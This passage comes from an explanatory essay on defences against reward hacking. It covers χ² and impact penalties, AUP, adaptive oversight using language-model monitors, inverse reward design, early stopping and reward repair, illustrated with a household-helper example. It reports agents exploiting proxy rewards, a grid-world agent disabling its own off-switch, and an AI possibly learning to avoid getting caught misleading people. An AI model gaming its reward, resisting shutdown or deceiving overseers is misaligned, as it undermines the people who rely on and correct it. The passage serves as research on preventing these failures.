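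This definition is less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues, which almost no proxy can satisfy. It also leads to a guarantee. Write π₀ for the trusted policy, σ for the standard deviation of each reward under π₀, and μ for how often each policy visits each state and action. Then

$$\frac{J_{true}(\pi)-J_{true}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_{proxy}(\pi)-J_{proxy}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)}-1$$

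If the right-hand side is above zero, the true reward has improved. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the agent to maximise the proxy minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy√(1 − r²). The penalty is larger when the correlation r is weaker.

With the carer as the trusted policy, always holding Ana's door gives a χ² of about 1 and always blocking Ben's gives 999. If the true reward is the combined weighted sum and guilt term, which scored the actions 2, 3 and 1.5, its correlation with Ana's bits is 0.99 and λ is about 0.08. After the penalty, always choosing HOLD scores 2.9 and always choosing BLOCK scores 1.5. The policy with the highest score after the penalty still blocks Ben's door 1.6 per cent of the time. If the carer had never blocked Ben's door, the penalty for blocking it would be infinite.

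Chatbot developers already penalise departures from a trusted model, usually by comparing the probabilities of actions with a measure called KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues give two reasons to change this. Small differences in action can lead to very different states, as when slightly less insulin at each step takes a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. KL divergence also gives relatively little weight to rare events. If a policy visits a state 1,000 times as often as the trusted policy does, that ratio enters KL divergence as its logarithm, 6.9, but enters χ² divergence as roughly 1,000.

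They tested the penalties in five settings. The table gives the median true reward, and higher is better.

| Setting | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
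| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The chatbot gives a single reply, so penalising its actions is equivalent to penalising its states, and the two columns differ only in the type of divergence. The new penalty beat the trusted policy in every test, but in the pandemic test it achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. The figures somewhat overstate how well the methods would do in practice, because they use the best penalty strength for each method, which can't be found without the true reward. Setting λ by the formula has a similar problem, because r also depends on the true reward.

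The trusted policy can itself be a weak point. Developers often train one to imitate people. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), a good imitator must be uncertain about what a person would do in an unfamiliar situation, which makes a KL penalty much less effective. If an imitator in a strange house assigns BLOCK a 5 per cent probability, the KL penalty for choosing it is only ln 20, or about 3, even if no carer would do it. The paper describes another form of imitation that would avoid this problem in theory.

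Byrnes raises a broader objection in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. He rules out methods that keep behaviour within familiar bounds because he expects that advanced AIs will have to come up with unfamiliar strategies, partly to counter other AIs that nobody controls. A household helper has much less need for them.

### Penalising large effects

An impact penalty discourages the agent from changing much, whether or not anyone has trusted behaviour to compare it with. Relative reachability, a measure by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, penalises an agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, generalises this to attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer supplies some extra goals, which can be random. Q_i(s, a) is the best return the agent could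 still earn on goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing:

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, so the penalty applies even if nobody mentioned vases. The hope is that an agent that can still pursue many random goals can also pursue the right one once the designer corrects the reward.

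Turner tested this in five small grid worlds. An ordinary agent pushed a crate irretrievably into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch. The AUP agent avoided all three and passed the other two tests. Relative reachability failed the off-switch test because it penalises only losses of ability, and an agent that stays switched on loses none. It also failed a test in which the agent earned reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counted as an effect, and the agent put it back on the belt after collecting the reward. AUP avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. A version of AUP that couldn't plan ahead failed the off-switch test.

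Later tests used SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which live cells form patterns that the agent can easily disturb. AUP needed only one extra goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. In the hardest task, the AUP agent earned 111 per cent of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39 per cent as many side effects. In another task, AUP removed only a quarter of the side effects, and with a large λ the agent stopped moving.

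*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which studies how AI systems could learn to care for others, criticizes all these agents for preserving their own options rather than other people's. The helper gets no penalty for blocking Ben's door if it can still go everywhere itself and its extra goals concern only where it can go.

The designer could instead put the residents' bits in place of Q_i. BLOCK then changes Ana's and Ben's by 2 each, HOLD changes only Ana's, by 1, and the helper chooses HOLD if λ is between about 1.3 and 4. With a larger λ it waits, because the penalty also counts helping Ana as an impact. If the penalty counted only losses, the helper would choose HOLD at any λ above 2, but it would have less reason to accept being switched off. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* avoids the trade-off by first excluding actions that do unacceptable harm to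 the recipient, then using another objective to choose among the rest. That rule excludes BLOCK however much it benefits Ana, as long as the designer has listed Ben as a recipient.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, address a practical weakness of AUP, which has no principled way to choose λ. They replace the extra goals with scores from several overseers, such as small language models, and penalise actions whose scores differ from those of a safe default. They then adjust λ after every step:

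$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here ℓ is the harm just observed, α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η is the step size. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, one violation raises λ by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01, so nine clean steps cancel one violation. The long-run rate of harm provably settles at or below α, even if the situations are chosen to cause trouble.

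In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a text adventure game, with five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as overseers. Each copy watched for a different kind of wrongdoing.

| Setting | Ethical violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safest action | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

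The violation rate fell by about two fifths with no loss of reward, but stricter targets reduced the reward. The method learns from harm after it has happened, and somebody or something must notice the harm. With a target of 5 per cent, a helper that shut Ben in once in every 20 actions would be performing as intended. Overman and Bayati say that the method doesn't suit very rare catastrophes. It also assumes that the default action, WAIT, is harmless, which is false if Ana has fallen.

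### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer can make the agent uncertain about its reward instead of penalising it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on grass and dirt. The robot later drives into lava, which her reward doesn't cover.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the places where they test the robot. The written reward is therefore evidence of what Alice wants in those places and says little about anywhere else. If w is a candidate for the true reward's weights and φ̃ describes what the robot does in the test environment when it follows the written reward, then

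$$P(w \mid \text{written reward}) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) adjusts for candidates that would score any behaviour highly. It is very hard to compute exactly, so one approximation treats the written reward as a set of demonstrations and applies inverse reinforcement learning to them. Since there was no lava in the tests, a reward that penalises lava fits the evidence as well as one that ignores it. The robot remains unsure about lava and, if it also avoids risk, goes round.

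A helper needs to avoid risk when its reward may be wrong. Suppose the designer tested the helper only in houses where it couldn't block anyone's door. Shutting Ben in might then add 0, −5 or +5 to Ana's bits, all equally likely. BLOCK would score 4, −1 or 9, so a helper that went by the average, 4, would still choose it. A helper that judged each action by its worst plausible score would choose HOLD, which scores 3 in every case.

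In simulated grid worlds, the robot avoided lava even when it had only raw sensor readings and the designer had built no lava detector. When two sensors disagreed about a square, the robot went to a target that both recognised. These worlds were small, and the method needs a record of what the designer tested and a set of candidate rewards that includes one close to the true reward. A very cautious helper would also avoid good new things, such as a ramp. If BLOCK was possible in the test house and the designer didn't notice its effect on Ben, the method treats BLOCK as something the designer wanted.

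### Stopping training early

The content recommendation system improved its users' lives before it damaged them, so stopping it at the right moment would have kept the benefit. But a designer needs an independent measure to find that moment, and a sudden change of strategy, like the one that stranded cars on the slip road, may leave no time to react.

Byrnes considers a more ambitious version for future AIs that learn by updating their beliefs about the world and updating their desires to match the reward. If the desires keep updating, they come to match the reward's errors as well as what the designer intended. The designer could stop the desires from updating while letting the AI continue to learn facts.

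Byrnes thinks a simple cut-off would be too crude, because it works only if the AI learns the intended desire before the faulty one. A reward meant to teach "don't mislead people" could instead teach "don't get caught misleading people". The faulty version is no more complicated, and it is more directly linked to what the AI can observe, which is that people get annoyed when they catch it misleading them. Byrnes expects an AI to learn the faulty version first, so stopping early would preserve the wrong desire.

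Stopping has its own problems, even when the desire is good. Which desires become permanent may depend on accidents of training. More seriously, concepts such as "human flourishing" become unclear in situations unlike any the AI has met. Byrnes argues that people settle such cases by consulting their own feelings, which an AI doesn't have, so the AI might extend the concept in ways that people would find plainly wrong.

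He sees more promise in pausing updates selectively. He says people learn compassion when others are present and don't unlearn it when they are alone. A helper could similarly update its idea of Ana's disapproval only when she is there and knows what it has done. A commenter doubted that human instincts are such a good model, since people lived alongside slavery for most of history without objecting. The commenter thought much of morality comes from culture, which AIs can also learn, and that models like Claude already reason well about fairly unfamiliar cases. Byrnes had argued that such cases are less unfamiliar than they seem, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it.

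### Adding a few human labels

None of these safeguards tells the helper that it has ranked BLOCK and HOLD the wrong way round. A person could do so with a single comparison. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and learn a correction g from comparisons:

$$r_{new}(s,a,s') = r_{proxy}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

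Here s′ is the state that follows the action. The method works in rounds:

1. An agent trains on the current reward.
2. A judge compares episodes of its behaviour with episodes from a reference policy, which need not be a good one.
3. A neural network learns a g that explains the judge's choices. Training keeps g close to zero wherever the written reward already agreed with the judge. Where they disagreed, it prefers to lower the score of the worse episode than to raise that of the better one.

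In the house, HOLD would keep its score of 3. If the judge preferred HOLD nine times out of ten, the method would lower BLOCK from 4 to about 0.8.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on four tasks with known reward hacks:

| Task | Comparisons in two rounds | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes | 722 | Ahead of every other method |
| Traffic | 722 | Level with learning a reward from scratch |
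| Insulin | 3,042 | Ahead of every other method |
| Pandemic | 12,482 | Ahead of every other method |

The other methods included learning the whole reward from comparisons and penalizing the agent for departing from the reference policy. The penalty works badly when the reference policy is weak, since a strong penalty keeps the agent weak and a mild one lets it exploit the reward. In the tomato task, an agent that learned its reward from scratch was still standing on a single tomato plant after 1,800 comparisons, because it had learned that being near tomatoes was good.

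"A few" labels can therefore mean anything from several hundred to more than 12,000. People took three to five seconds to compare short clips for Christiano and colleagues. At that rate, 12,482 comparisons would take 10 to 17 hours, and these episodes are much longer than those clips. The effort might be smaller in practice, because each round of the tomato task paired 19 episodes from one policy with 19 from another, and ranking those 38 episodes would settle all 361 comparisons. A program, rather than people, generated the labels from the true reward, with some random errors, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with a judge who is tired, biased or can't see Ben's room. Each result is also an average of only three training runs. In the insulin task, agents that trained for much longer on the repaired reward eventually got worse again.

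There are good reasons to avoid labels entirely. Besides the usual drawbacks of human ratings, Ana may be too ill to give any. Even a few hundred labels also make it hard for a researcher to tell whether the good behaviour came from the label-free source or the human judges.

These reasons are weaker for a designer who is about to put a helper in someone's home. More training won't fix a reward that leaves Ben out, but Ben could point out the omission in a minute. The designer can collect the comparisons from recorded or simulated episodes before the helper arrives, so that the helper has less opportunity to influence the judges. Both residents should judge, since Ana might well prefer BLOCK. The designer will also need to keep some of the residents' judgements out of the repair and use them as an independent test.
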